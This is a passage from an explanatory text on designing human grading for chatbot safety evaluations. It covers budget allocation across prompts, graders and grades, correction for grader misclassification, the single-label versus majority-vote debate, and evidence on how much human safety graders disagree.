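Sanders and colleagues criticised Woodward and Joe on this point. They argued that investigators work within limits on money, time and expertise, rather than with a fixed number of observations, and that adding a question uses different amounts of these resources than adding a rater.

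Suppose a prompt costs $10 to write and check, a grader costs $150 to recruit and train, a grade costs $2, and the evaluator has $12,000. The budget is

$$10N + 150R + 2M = 12{,}000$$

Adding one prompt to $N$ existing ones reduces the error variance by roughly $V_p/N^2$. Per dollar, that is $V_p/(c_p N^2)$, where $c_p$ is the price of a prompt. The same reasoning applies to graders at price $c_g$ and grades at price $c_m$. If a dollar spent on prompts reduced the error by more than a dollar spent on graders, the evaluator could improve the design by moving money from graders to prompts. At the best split no such move helps, so

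$$\frac{V_p}{c_p N^2} = \frac{V_g}{c_g R^2} = \frac{V_e}{c_m M^2}$$

Taking square roots gives the *square-root rule*: the best quantity of each item to buy is proportional to $\sqrt{V/c}$, where $V$ is the item's variance component and $c$ is its price. The money spent on each item is then proportional to $\sqrt{V c}$.

| | Component | Price | $\sqrt{Vc}$ | Share of budget | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
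| Prompts | 0.060 | $10 | 0.775 | 32% | 384 |
| Graders | 0.010 | $150 | 1.225 | 51% | 40 |
| Grades | 0.090 | $2 | 0.424 | 18% | 1,050 |

The 1,050 grades come to 2.7 per prompt. The smallest error variance possible on this budget is the square of the sum of the $\sqrt{Vc}$ column, divided by the budget, or 2.424² / 12,000 = 0.00049. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Doubling the budget doubles all three quantities and reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

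Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, derived the rule in this form from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also proves that no other split does better. He didn't claim the idea was new. Stuart had used the same inequality for sample surveys in 1954, and Cochran's textbook on survey sampling contains many such results. A polling organisation faces much the same problem when it chooses how many towns to visit and how many people to interview in each.

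The crossed design is less flexible under a budget because the numbers of prompts and graders determine the number of grades. At the same prices, the best crossed design has about 160 prompts and 22 graders. It needs about 3,500 grades, which use more than half the budget, and its standard error is 2.9 points.

If the aim is a rate that would hold for other graders, the components imply the rotating design, even though it spends $150 on training each person and then only $52 on having them grade 26 responses. A team that already has trained graders should use all of them, because $c_g$ is close to zero for those people.

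### How much a wrong split costs

The standard error changes little if the evaluator departs from 2.7 grades per prompt. If the evaluator keeps 40 graders and spends the other $6,000 on prompts and grades, the standard error is 2.3 points with one grade per prompt, 2.2 with three, 2.3 with five and 2.4 with ten.

The number of graders matters more. With three grades per prompt and the whole budget spent each time, the standard error is 5.9 points for three graders, 3.4 for ten, 2.6 for 20, 2.2 for 40 and 2.5 for 60. Any number from 20 to 60 gives an error fairly close to the lowest. Many evaluations use about three graders, which is a poor choice.

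These figures treat the components as known, but the 95% interval for the grader component ran from about 0.0025 to 0.07. The best design has 27 graders at the bottom of that range and 58 at the top. Using 40 graders instead raises the standard error by only 0.1 points at the bottom and 0.4 points at the top, so a rough pilot is good enough for choosing the split. It is much worse at predicting the precision, because the standard error with 40 graders would be 1.7 points at the bottom of the range and 4.5 at the top.

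### What moves when prices change

The number of grades per prompt follows from the rule by dividing $M$ by $N$:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_e}{V_p} \times \frac{c_p}{c_m}}$$

This formula does not depend on the budget or the price of a grader. More grades per prompt are worth buying when graders' quirks and slips are large compared with the differences between prompts, or when prompts are expensive compared with grades. If the formula gives less than 1, the evaluator should buy one grade for each prompt, since an ungraded prompt contributes nothing. With the pilot's components and $2 grades, the formula gives less than 1 when a prompt costs less than $1.33.

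Changing one price at a time, with $12,000 to spend, gives:

| Change | Prompts | Graders | Grades | Grades per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 40 | 1,050 | 2.7 | 2.2 points |
| Prompt costs $1 | 1,416 | 52 | 1,416 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| Prompt costs $100 | 72 | 24 | 621 | 8.7 | 3.7 points |
| Grader costs $15 | 586 | 195 | 1,605 | 2.7 | 1.4 points |
| Grader costs $1,500 | 183 | 6 | 502 | 2.7 | 4.6 points |
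| Grade costs $20 | 254 | 29 | 254 | 1 | 3.1 points |

Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability treats items as cheap, because each one takes only a call to the model, and raters as expensive. That assumption favors one grade per prompt. It fits an evaluation that draws prompts from a large existing collection, but not one where a clinician spends an hour writing each scenario. If each prompt costs $100, the best number is nearly nine grades per prompt, and three would be too few to make good use of the prompts.

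The best split also depends on how the graders' contract is written. In an example from Sanders, a test constructor has $3,000 and pays $40 for each essay question. If a rater charges $80 to mark all the pupils' answers to one question, the best design has eight questions and four raters. If a rater instead charges $80 to mark any number of questions, the same budget covers 41 questions and 17 raters, and the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.83 to 0.97. Few raters would accept the second contract for long, but salaried staff work under terms closer to it than freelancers paid by the response.

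At about the same time, Marcoulides and Goldstein, who had published on resource constraints in 1990, applied the approach to marketing surveys in *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints*. They point out that the problem is trivial with only one facet, because the researcher buys as many questions as the money allows. One of their examples is a ten-question scale of brand loyalty. Asking five questions on one occasion instead of ten lowers the coefficient from 0.84 to 0.79, but asking the same five on three occasions raises it to 0.91, so in this example the money is better spent on more occasions than on more questions.

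Most of this literature maximises a reliability coefficient, which measures how well scores distinguish between people. Marcoulides (1993) instead minimised the error variance of a mean under a budget, which is closer to estimating an unsafe rate. Meyer, Liu and Mashburn (2014) applied budget-constrained designs to evaluating teaching.

### Comparing two models

When the same graders grade two models on the same prompts, the model-by-prompt and model-by-grader interactions replace the prompt and grader main effects. The error variance of the difference between the models is twice the relative error, with $M$, now the number of grades per model, in place of $NR$. In the invented example, the variance components are 0.020 for model-by-prompt, 0.002 for model-by-grader and 0.060 for the remainder. The evaluator pays once for each prompt and grader but buys grades in pairs, one per model, so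 the price of a grade is effectively $4.

The square-root rule gives 361 prompts, 30 graders and 990 grades for each model. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. If the evaluator had instead run two separate evaluations at $6,000 each, with different prompts and different people, the standard error would have been 4.4 points.

Fewer graders are needed than before because most of the severity has cancelled, and their share of the budget drops from 51% to 37%. The number of grades per prompt is still 2.7, but only by coincidence. The remainder is now twice as large relative to the prompt component, and this is offset by grades costing twice as much. With ten models on the same prompts, each extra grade per prompt costs $20 and the best number falls to 1.2. A leaderboard, where many models share one set of prompts, should therefore usually buy fewer grades per response than an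 evaluation of a single model.

The same substitution works for crossed designs. With 1,200 grades per model, the best split is √(1,200 × 0.020/0.002), or about 110 prompts, with 11 graders. In Brennan's example of three essay questions and two raters, whose variance components NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) also uses, adding questions helps more than adding raters. The error variance for comparing people is 0.09, more than half of it from the person-by-question interaction. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the error variance to 0.055, and doubling the number of raters only to 0.07.

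Psychologists have the same problem when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words, under two conditions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) extend their 2014 work and describe the possible designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. The people correspond to graders, the stimuli to prompts and the conditions to models. The same terms cancel when everyone responds to every stimulus under both conditions.

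They also describe a *counterbalanced* design, in which each person responds to each stimulus only once but sees half the stimuli under one condition and half under the other. With two chatbots, every grader grades both models, but never on the same prompt. Differences in grader severity still cancel, but the grader-by-prompt interaction (0.030 in the example) doesn't, which raises the standard error from 1.9 points to 2.1. The design may still be preferable, because when graders see both answers to a prompt, a very bad answer from one model may make them more lenient toward the other. Judd and colleagues assume in their statistical models that no such carry-over occurs.

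### Where the error stops falling

All of this assumes that the evaluator can buy more of everything, but often one of the quantities is limited. There may be only three psychiatrists who speak the language and are willing to do the work, or the prompts may come from a fixed set of 40 real incidents.

If the number of graders $R$ can't rise, the error variance can't fall below $V_g/R$, however many prompts and grades the evaluator buys. With three graders, the standard error therefore can't fall below 5.8 points. The best design for those three has a standard error of 6.0 points with $6,000 and 5.9 with $12,000. Because the second $6,000 reduces the standard error by only 0.1 points, the evaluator would do better to spend it on finding a fourth psychiatrist, even at a very high price. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat the three as a fixed panel and claim only to know what those three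 think.

A ceiling on prompts works the same way. With 40 prompts, the standard error of one model's rate can't fall below 3.9 points. More generally, Stanford AIMS Lab says that items and raters can substitute for each other only up to a limit.

The floor also limits the *statistical power* of comparisons, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose one model's true unsafe rate is 5 points higher than another's. With the 3.2-point floor for 40 shared prompts, an evaluation using the usual 5% significance threshold would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take at least 126 prompts, no matter how many graders took part.

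Evaluators can easily miss the floor because a standard error that leaves out one facet will keep shrinking. If the analysis treats the 40 prompts as fixed, adding graders keeps narrowing the reported interval, even though the result still depends on which 40 prompts the team happened to write. Judd and colleagues blame analyses that ignore one of the two samples for many psychology findings that other laboratories couldn't replicate.

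Running the evaluation again on the same prompts won't reveal the problem either, because it repeats any luck in the choice of prompts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them than the original study. For a safety evaluation, that means setting aside part of the budget for a second set of prompts, preferably written by someone else.

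## When a second grade is worth more than a new prompt

The square-root rule minimises random error, which shrinks as the evaluator buys more prompts, graders and grades, but systematic mistakes don't shrink. If graders wrongly flag 3% of safe responses, that is about 30 in 1,000 or 3,000 in 100,000, and the measured unsafe rate will be too high by the same amount either way. Statisticians call this *misclassification bias*.

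The term assumes that each response has a correct verdict, which graders can get wrong. Generalizability theory doesn't assume that, and its universe score includes any mistake that graders commonly make. To talk about bias, the evaluator needs an outside standard, such as the verdict the policy's authors would reach after careful review.

### A model that is rarely unsafe

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, and graders flag 90% of the unsafe responses (their *sensitivity*) and pass 97% of the safe ones (their *specificity*). Out of 1,000 responses, they flag nine of the ten unsafe ones and about 30 of the 990 safe ones. With one grade per response, the observed unsafe rate is therefore 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of the flags are false.

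In general, if $\theta$ is the true unsafe rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the observed rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The size of the bias depends heavily on $\theta$. For a model with a true rate of 20%, the same graders give 20.4%, because the unsafe responses they miss nearly offset the safe ones they flag. So a team could test its graders in a pilot with provocative prompts, find that their mistakes barely change the measured rate, and then report almost four times the true rate for a safer model.

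Survey researchers have the same trouble with rare events. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* says false positives led to the claim that Americans use guns in self-defence many millions of times a year. *It's JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* (2025), a statistics blog post, makes the same objection to a survey that asked people whether they had ever been present at a mass shooting.

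If graders make mistakes independently, a majority vote removes most of the bias. At least two of three graders will flag 97.2% of the unsafe responses but only 0.26% of the safe ones, so the observed rate falls to 1.2%.

### Regrading only the flagged responses

Grading every response three times is a wasteful way to remove false flags, since 961 of the 1,000 responses weren't flagged the first time. The evaluator can instead send only the 39 flagged responses to two more graders and count a response as unsafe if at least one of them agrees with the flag. On average, this keeps 8.9 of the nine correct flags and fewer than two of the 30 false ones. The observed rate is then 1.1%, and the process takes about 1,077 grades instead of 3,000.

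Here are each method's results for 3,000 grades, assuming prompts are free and all graders have the same error rates. The total error is the typical distance from the true value of 1%, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Method | Prompts | Expected rate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade each | 3,000 | 3.9% | 0.35 points | 2.89 points |
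| Majority of three | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.35 points | 0.42 points |
| Regrade flagged responses | 2,785 | 1.1% | 0.19 points | 0.21 points |

Medical laboratories confirm positive HIV results with a second, different test because even an accurate first test produces false positives. HealthKnowledge, a public-health teaching site, gives the example of a test that is right for 99.9% of both infected and uninfected people. In a population of a million with 1% infected, it catches 9,990 cases but also gives 990 uninfected people a positive result.

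The regraders shouldn't know that a colleague has flagged the response, or they may just agree with the flag. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which had people check an automated judge's verdicts on film and product recommendations, acknowledges that showing those verdicts on its form pulled people towards them. Mixing some unflagged responses into the batch hides which ones were flagged and adds very little to the cost.

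Selective regrading can't recover unsafe responses that passed at the first look. In the example, graders miss one of the ten unsafe responses at the first look and wrongly clear another 0.1 on average at the second. The final rate is still close to 1%, partly because the 1.8 remaining false flags offset these losses. If all the graders caught only 60% of unsafe responses, first-round flags would fall only slightly, from 39 to 36 per 1,000. But the final rate would drop to 0.7%, and half of the unsafe responses would go uncounted.

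Regrading a small random sample of the passed responses wouldn't help much either. About one in 960 of them is unsafe, so a sample of 200 would contain no unsafe responses four times out of five. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, studies the equivalent problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm only positive results, for cases where everyone first takes two tests. For a safety evaluation, two people could grade the same large batch, with an expert checking everything that either of them flags. Of the unsafe responses that the second grader caught, the share that the first also caught is an estimate of the first grader's sensitivity. This estimate will be too high if both graders tend to miss the same subtle cases.

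Selective regrading also works poorly for models that are often unsafe. When the true unsafe rate is 20%, it gives an estimate of 18.0%, because few flags are false and regrading mostly removes correct ones. One grade per response does best at that rate, with a total error of 0.8 percentage points for 3,000 grades, compared with 1.3 for majority voting and 2.2 for selective regrading.

### When graders share a mistake

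Voting only removes mistakes that graders make independently. If the written policy bans "instructions for self-harm" but doesn't mention safety information, every grader might flag a response that warns a reader how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and a third would flag it for the same reason as the first two.

In the example, graders wrongly flag 3% of safe responses. If a third of these false flags come from a misreading that all graders share, a majority of three gives an observed rate of 2.1%, rather than the 1.2% it gives when errors are independent. If two-thirds do, the rate is 3.0%. If all of them do, it is 3.9%, the same as with one grader, at three times the price. Shared errors make selective regrading less effective in much the same way.

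Agreement between graders doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. If their mistakes are independent, a second grader confirms about 23% of first-round flags. If two-thirds of the false flags are shared, the second grader confirms about 72%, which makes the panel look more reliable. To find shared mistakes, someone who knows what the policy is meant to cover has to read a sample of the confirmed flags. If the policy turns out to be unclear, rewriting one sentence of it will help more than tripling the number of grades, though it won't settle principled disagreements such as those among clinicians.

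### Correcting the rate from known error rates

If the evaluator already knows how often graders make each kind of mistake, a second grade may be unnecessary. Solving the equation for the observed rate gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or exactly 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out the sampling error of the result when the error rates are estimates.

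*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to the results of an automated judge with error rates close to those of the invented graders. The judge decided whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those figures, the formula turns an observed 5% into 2.1% but leaves an observed 20% almost unchanged. The researchers' corrections were also largest where the raw rates were lowest.

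With 3,000 grades and perfectly known error rates, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.40 points, about as good as majority voting. But the estimate of specificity has to be extremely accurate. The formula subtracts 3 points of expected false flags from an observed 3.9%, so a small error in the 3 points changes the result a lot. If the evaluator assumes graders wrongly flag 3% of this model's safe responses, the corrected rate is −0.1% when they actually flag 2% and 2.1% when they flag 4%.

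Estimating the specificity from 200 responses known to be safe would add a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the unsafe rate itself. Reducing that to 0.2 points would take about 9,400 known-safe responses, whereas selective regrading reached the same total error with 3,000 grades in all. The correction is therefore a poor choice for rare failures unless a very large validation study already exists.

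A worked example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) has this weakness. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arises because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In the audit of recommendation systems, one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

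Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates also have to carry over from the validation data to the new evaluation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about reusing one grader's error rates for several models. Graders could easily misjudge a model with an unusual style at a different rate. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when a grader is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

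The formula also fails when nothing is flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate was zero or less whatever error rates were entered. Selective regrading would also have failed, because there were no flagged items to regrade.

### The theorem that favours one label

So far, repeated grades look good for rare failures. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a theorem that seems to favor single grades. They compare two binary classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into two categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. People label a set of test examples, sometimes wrongly, and the classifier that matches more of the labels wins. Dorner and Hardt ask whether a fixed budget of labels is better used to label many examples once each or fewer examples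 several times each, with a majority vote on each one.

Cleaning up test labels by voting has long been normal practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* gives a reason for this, arguing that label errors can destabilise the benchmarks used to compare models. But Dorner and Hardt show that for a large enough budget, one label per example gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

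The argument starts by scoring each example. It counts +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two classifiers give the same answer. The better classifier wins if the total is positive. If each label is correct with probability $q$ and the classifiers' true accuracies differ by $\epsilon$, the average score per example is

$$(2q - 1)\,\epsilon$$

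Label errors shrink this average score but don't change its sign as long as $q$ is above one half. Voting increases the average by raising $q$. With $q$ = 0.8, a majority of three is correct 89.6% of the time, which multiplies the average by 1.32. But collecting three labels per example leaves a third as many examples, which multiplies the random error by √3, or about 1.73. Three votes can't make up for that, because they multiply the average by at most 1.5.

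That comparison relies on rough bounds, so it isn't a proof. Dorner and Hardt complete it with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the chance of picking the wrong classifier falls as examples are added. For every odd number of votes above one, that chance falls more slowly per label than it does with single labels. If two independent classifiers are 75% and 85% accurate, labels are correct 75% of the time and the budget is 1,500 labels, their formula puts the chance of a wrong pick at no more than 0.3% with single labels and 2.5% with a majority of three.

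The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and different people's labels are independent given the example.
- Labels are at least as accurate on examples where only the better classifier is right as on those where only the worse one is.
- Differences in how hard examples are to label don't weaken voting disproportionately on the examples where the better classifier is wrong.
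- Unlabelled examples cost next to nothing.

The second assumption can fail, for example, if the worse classifier learned the labellers' habitual mistakes from its training data. The worse classifier may then be expected to score higher, and a larger test set makes that more certain. Single labels still did better in two-thirds of the cases Dorner and Hardt tried where this assumption failed. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small test sets that the theorem doesn't cover, and found no real exception when the assumptions held. They conjecture that the result holds for test sets of every size.

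They don't claim that single labels measure accuracy correctly. If labels are right 80% of the time, classifiers that are really 90% and 85% accurate will appear 74% and 71% accurate. Both figures are far too low, but the ranking is correct. Their list of exceptions includes cases where the precise error rate matters more than the ranking.

### From classifiers to chatbots

The theorem applies directly to a choice between two automated graders, because both are judged against the same human label. Comparing two chatbots is different because each writes its own responses, so a false flag affects only one of them.

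If graders make the same kinds of mistakes on both models, the bias still doesn't change which model ranks as safer. With the graders in the example, models with true unsafe rates of 1% and 3% get observed rates of 3.9% and 5.6%. But every false flag adds random error to the comparison, whereas in Dorner and Hardt's setting a wrong label makes no difference when the two classifiers agree. When unsafe responses are rare, most flags are false, and this random error can outweigh the advantage of more prompts.

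The table gives the expected gap, in standard errors, between two models' observed rates with 3,000 grades per model, assuming all responses are independent. A larger gap means a more certain ranking.

| True unsafe rates | One grade each | Majority of three | Regrade flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 1% and 3% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.2% and 1% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

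One grade per prompt is the best of the three designs when unsafe responses are common but the worst when they are rarest, even for ranking. Selective regrading does best in both of the rarer cases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only designs that give every example the same number of labels. Dorner and Hardt say that adaptive strategies, such as adding a third label only when the first two disagree, could make repeated labels more competitive, but they leave the question open.

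The ranking of two models can be wrong when graders misjudge one more often than the other. Suppose the safer model has a true rate of 1%, but it explains its refusals by describing the danger in detail, and graders wrongly flag 5% of its safe responses. The other model has a true rate of 3%, and graders wrongly flag 2% of its safe responses. With one grade per response, the observed rates are 5.9% for the safer model and 4.6% for the other, and adding prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more convincing. If graders' mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three grades ranks the models correctly, with observed rates of 1.7% and 3.0%.

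Later work has mostly agreed with Dorner and Hardt about ranking. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) never collects a second grade of the same output, and cites as support a 2025 study by Riley and colleagues that used real annotations. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies a different problem, predicting how the rest of a panel will vote. In all 15 budget settings it simulated, spreading labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. A second label on the same item still helped, but well under half as much as the first.

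*STABLEVAL* (2026) more directly addresses the distinction between rates and rankings. In its simulations, every method ranked systems correctly more than 98.8% of the time even with some adversarial annotators, though rankings of closely matched systems were more fragile. More labels per item reduced the error in the systems' scores. None of these studies tests whether single grades still rank models well when unsafe responses are rare and most flags are false, the case where the arithmetic above gives a different answer.

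In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), spreading a small total number of comparisons over more judges made the ranking worse, because the method summarises each judge separately and had too little data on each. With plenty of comparisons, more judges improved the ranking. An evaluator who plans to estimate each grader's error rates therefore needs enough grades from each person.

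### Deciding about one response

More prompts are almost no help when the evaluator needs a verdict on one particular response. The number of grades needed depends on how likely that response was to be unsafe before anyone graded it. With the graders from the example and a 1% unsafe rate, a response with a single flag has a 23% chance of being unsafe. Epidemiologists call this the *positive predictive value*, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula as true flags divided by all flags. If a second grader independently flags the same response, the chance rises to 90%, and a third flag takes it above 99%. If three graders split two to one for "unsafe", the chance is only 48%.

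For a borderline response that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a majority vote works better. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives an upper limit on the probability that a vote of $n$ graders is wrong:

$$2e^{-n(1-2\eta)^2/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the graders' average error rate. The limit falls exponentially as graders are added, but it is very cautious. For graders who are wrong 10% of the time, it takes 17 of them to guarantee an error below 1%, while an exact calculation shows that five are enough. If they are wrong 30% of the time, five graders still reach the wrong verdict in 16% of cases.

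Using better graders is an alternative to using more of them. If a specialist catches 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags only 0.3% of safe ones, a response they flag has a 76% chance of being unsafe, compared with 23% for one flagged by an ordinary grader. Flags from two ordinary graders are still stronger evidence than a flag from one specialist, provided the two aren't misreading the policy in the same way.

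## How far human graders of safety disagree

In the invented pilot, graders' severity accounted for 6% of the variance in single grades. Judging from real grades, this figure seems too low, at least for people with little training. The evidence comes from members of the public who grade online for pay and from clinicians who grade chatbots' replies to people in distress.

### A crowd that graded everything

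DICES-350, the fully crossed half of the DICES data, contains 350 provocative conversations with Google's LaMDA chatbot. A quarter of them are about race and 18% about politics, but only 1% are about violence. Experts judged 40% of the conversations benign, 20% debatable and the rest moderately or extremely harmful. After the researchers excluded careless graders, 104 people and 36,400 grades remained.

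Few teams could afford this many grades. At $2 each, they would cost about $73,000, nearly all of it spent on regrading conversations that already had a grade.

Because everyone read the same conversations, a grader who flags far more of them than the others is stricter. With 350 grades each, chance moves a grader's unsafe rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can also draw small panels from the large one and compare their results. They still can't separate a grader's lasting quirks from one-off mistakes, because nobody graded the same conversation twice.

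### Race, topic and individual severity

In 2025, analysts fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the DICES-350 grades to see whether graders' severity varied with their race, age and gender. Asian graders called 39.1% of the conversations unsafe and White graders 28.7%. The other 58 graders, who included Black, Latino and multiracial people, called 33.9% unsafe. Age and gender made no detectable difference.

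The analysts call these percentages detection rates. But someone who flags more conversations doesn't necessarily detect more harm, because some of the extra flags may be false.

The racial gap is also quite uncertain, since it compares 21 Asian graders with 25 White ones. For conversations about gender and sexuality, the model's reference topic, the model estimates that White graders' log-odds of saying "unsafe" are 1.05 lower than Asian graders', with a standard error of 0.47. Their odds of saying "unsafe" are therefore about 0.35 times those of Asian graders, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.88. The model lets the gap vary by topic, and for conversations about health the estimated gap shrinks to 0.37 in log-odds.

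The model includes 12 such interactions between race and topic, and only one of the published results passes the 5% significance threshold. With 12 independent tests, at least one would pass nearly half the time even if the racial gap were the same for every topic.

The variance between graders and the variance between conversations would be the most useful numbers for planning an evaluation. The model estimates both, but the analysts didn't publish them. Although the DICES data are open, it is hard to find a published analysis that splits the variance in grades into prompt, grader and residual parts.

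The standard error does allow a rough calculation of the grader component. The uncertainty in a gap between two groups of people comes mainly from how much people differ within each group. For the standard error to be 0.47, graders must differ with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{0.47}{\sqrt{1/21 + 1/25}} = 1.6$$

Part of that is noise, because the model seems to have been fitted to only 10,000 of the 36,400 grades, or about 13 per person on the reference topic. The sample size can be worked out from two reported measures of fit, AIC and BIC, which differ by $k(\ln n - 2)$ for a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations. Here the difference is 216.3 with 30 parameters, so $n$ is almost exactly 10,000. Allowing for the noise lowers the standard deviation to about 1.4.

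On the percentage scale, a typical grader's unsafe rate would then be 17 to 21 points away from the average grader's, depending on how much the conversations vary. The corresponding figure in the invented pilot was 10 points. Severity would account for roughly a sixth of the variance in single grades. If three such people graded everything, their severity alone would give the unsafe rate a standard error of about 11 points. These estimates all come from one published standard error, and a few hours of analysis of the downloadable data could improve them.

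If the estimate is about right, race explains only about 3% of the differences in severity. Two graders of the same race would typically differ by about 20 points, twice the gap between the Asian and White averages. Recruiting one person from each group is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting more people, though leaving a group out can still bias the rate.

### Is 70% agreement a ceiling?

The same analysts simulated teams of three to ten graders drawn from the DICES crowd and calculated what they call reliability. It averaged 62.2% for teams of three, 65.8% for six, 69.0% for eight and 70.3% for ten. Two of the 12 team configurations reached 70%, which they concluded is a practical upper bound for safety evaluation.

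Their results don't support that, because the largest team they tried had ten members and the figure was still rising at that size. It rose 1.3 points between eight members and ten. If it kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of team size, a team of 20 would reach about 75%. This is an extrapolation, but the analysts could have checked it, because the data contain 104 graders.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The analysts say they calculated agreement between pairs of graders and then took a majority vote. But average agreement between pairs doesn't depend on team size, because two graders from a team of ten agree as often, on average, as two from a team of three. The percentage also doesn't change with team size the way the reliability of the graders' average score would. If the average of three graders' scores had a reliability of 0.62, the average of ten would have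 about 0.85, and the figure would approach 1 as the team grew.

The analysts also report that more diverse teams were more reliable, with a correlation of 0.58. But larger teams also tended to be more diverse, so it is fairer to compare teams of the same size. The best team of eight, with three Asian, two White and three other graders, reached 70.1%, compared with an average of 69.0% for that size. Going from three members to ten made a much bigger difference.

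### Graders of generated images

A larger group of graders allows a better test of demographic differences. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of grades for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The 637 graders came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person graded about 50 images, so DIVE has a rotating design, with about 32 grades per image and 31,980 in all.

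Graders rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but it works for any number of graders and doesn't require every grader to rate every item.

The researchers had chosen images that were likely to divide people. Every image already had six safety labels, one from the person who submitted it and five from graders trained in safety policy. The researchers took evenly split images first and unanimous ones last. This made sense for studying disagreement, but it removes the clear cases and so reduces the variance between prompts. A typical set of images would probably give a higher alpha with the same graders.

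Ratings differed slightly between demographic groups. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black grader compared with a White one, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. All three differences were statistically significant, but with nearly 32,000 grades even very small differences can be. The probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people judged how harmful others would find the image. An evaluator can therefore reduce the disagreement slightly by asking that question instead, but the score then measures how harmful graders think others would find the image.

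Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five grades from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the comparison panels passed. The trained policy graders also passed many images in this category that the crowd considered harmful. That may be acceptable if an evaluator wants to apply the company's policy, but not if the goal is to learn how the public would react.

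The Rasch analysis combined Black and Latino graders, which may hide some of the pattern in how graders disagree. In DIVE, younger Black graders agreed with one another noticeably more than with graders outside their group, but Latino graders as a whole did not.

### Three psychiatrists

Expert graders can still disagree. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate all 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as potential harm, empathy and clinical correctness. The pooled reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings, ICC(2,1), was 0.269, and for individual factors it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled reliability to 0.525. At this level of agreement, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which the researchers call excellent.

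This is probably partly because the replies differed little. Most came from capable commercial models, and the psychiatrists' average ratings ranged from 3.6 to 4.2 out of 5.

Graders disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The difference between suicide and attention-deficit disorder was statistically significant, but its 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.26 points, so it may be very small.

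The lowest ICC, 0.087, was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply acknowledges the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they rarely reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another averaged 3.8 and was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20, which the researchers describe as structured disagreement worse than chance, but a constant difference in severity is enough to produce a negative alpha. The researchers also point out that the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the lenient one gave a 4, but the strict one gave a 2 in 92% of all cases anyway.

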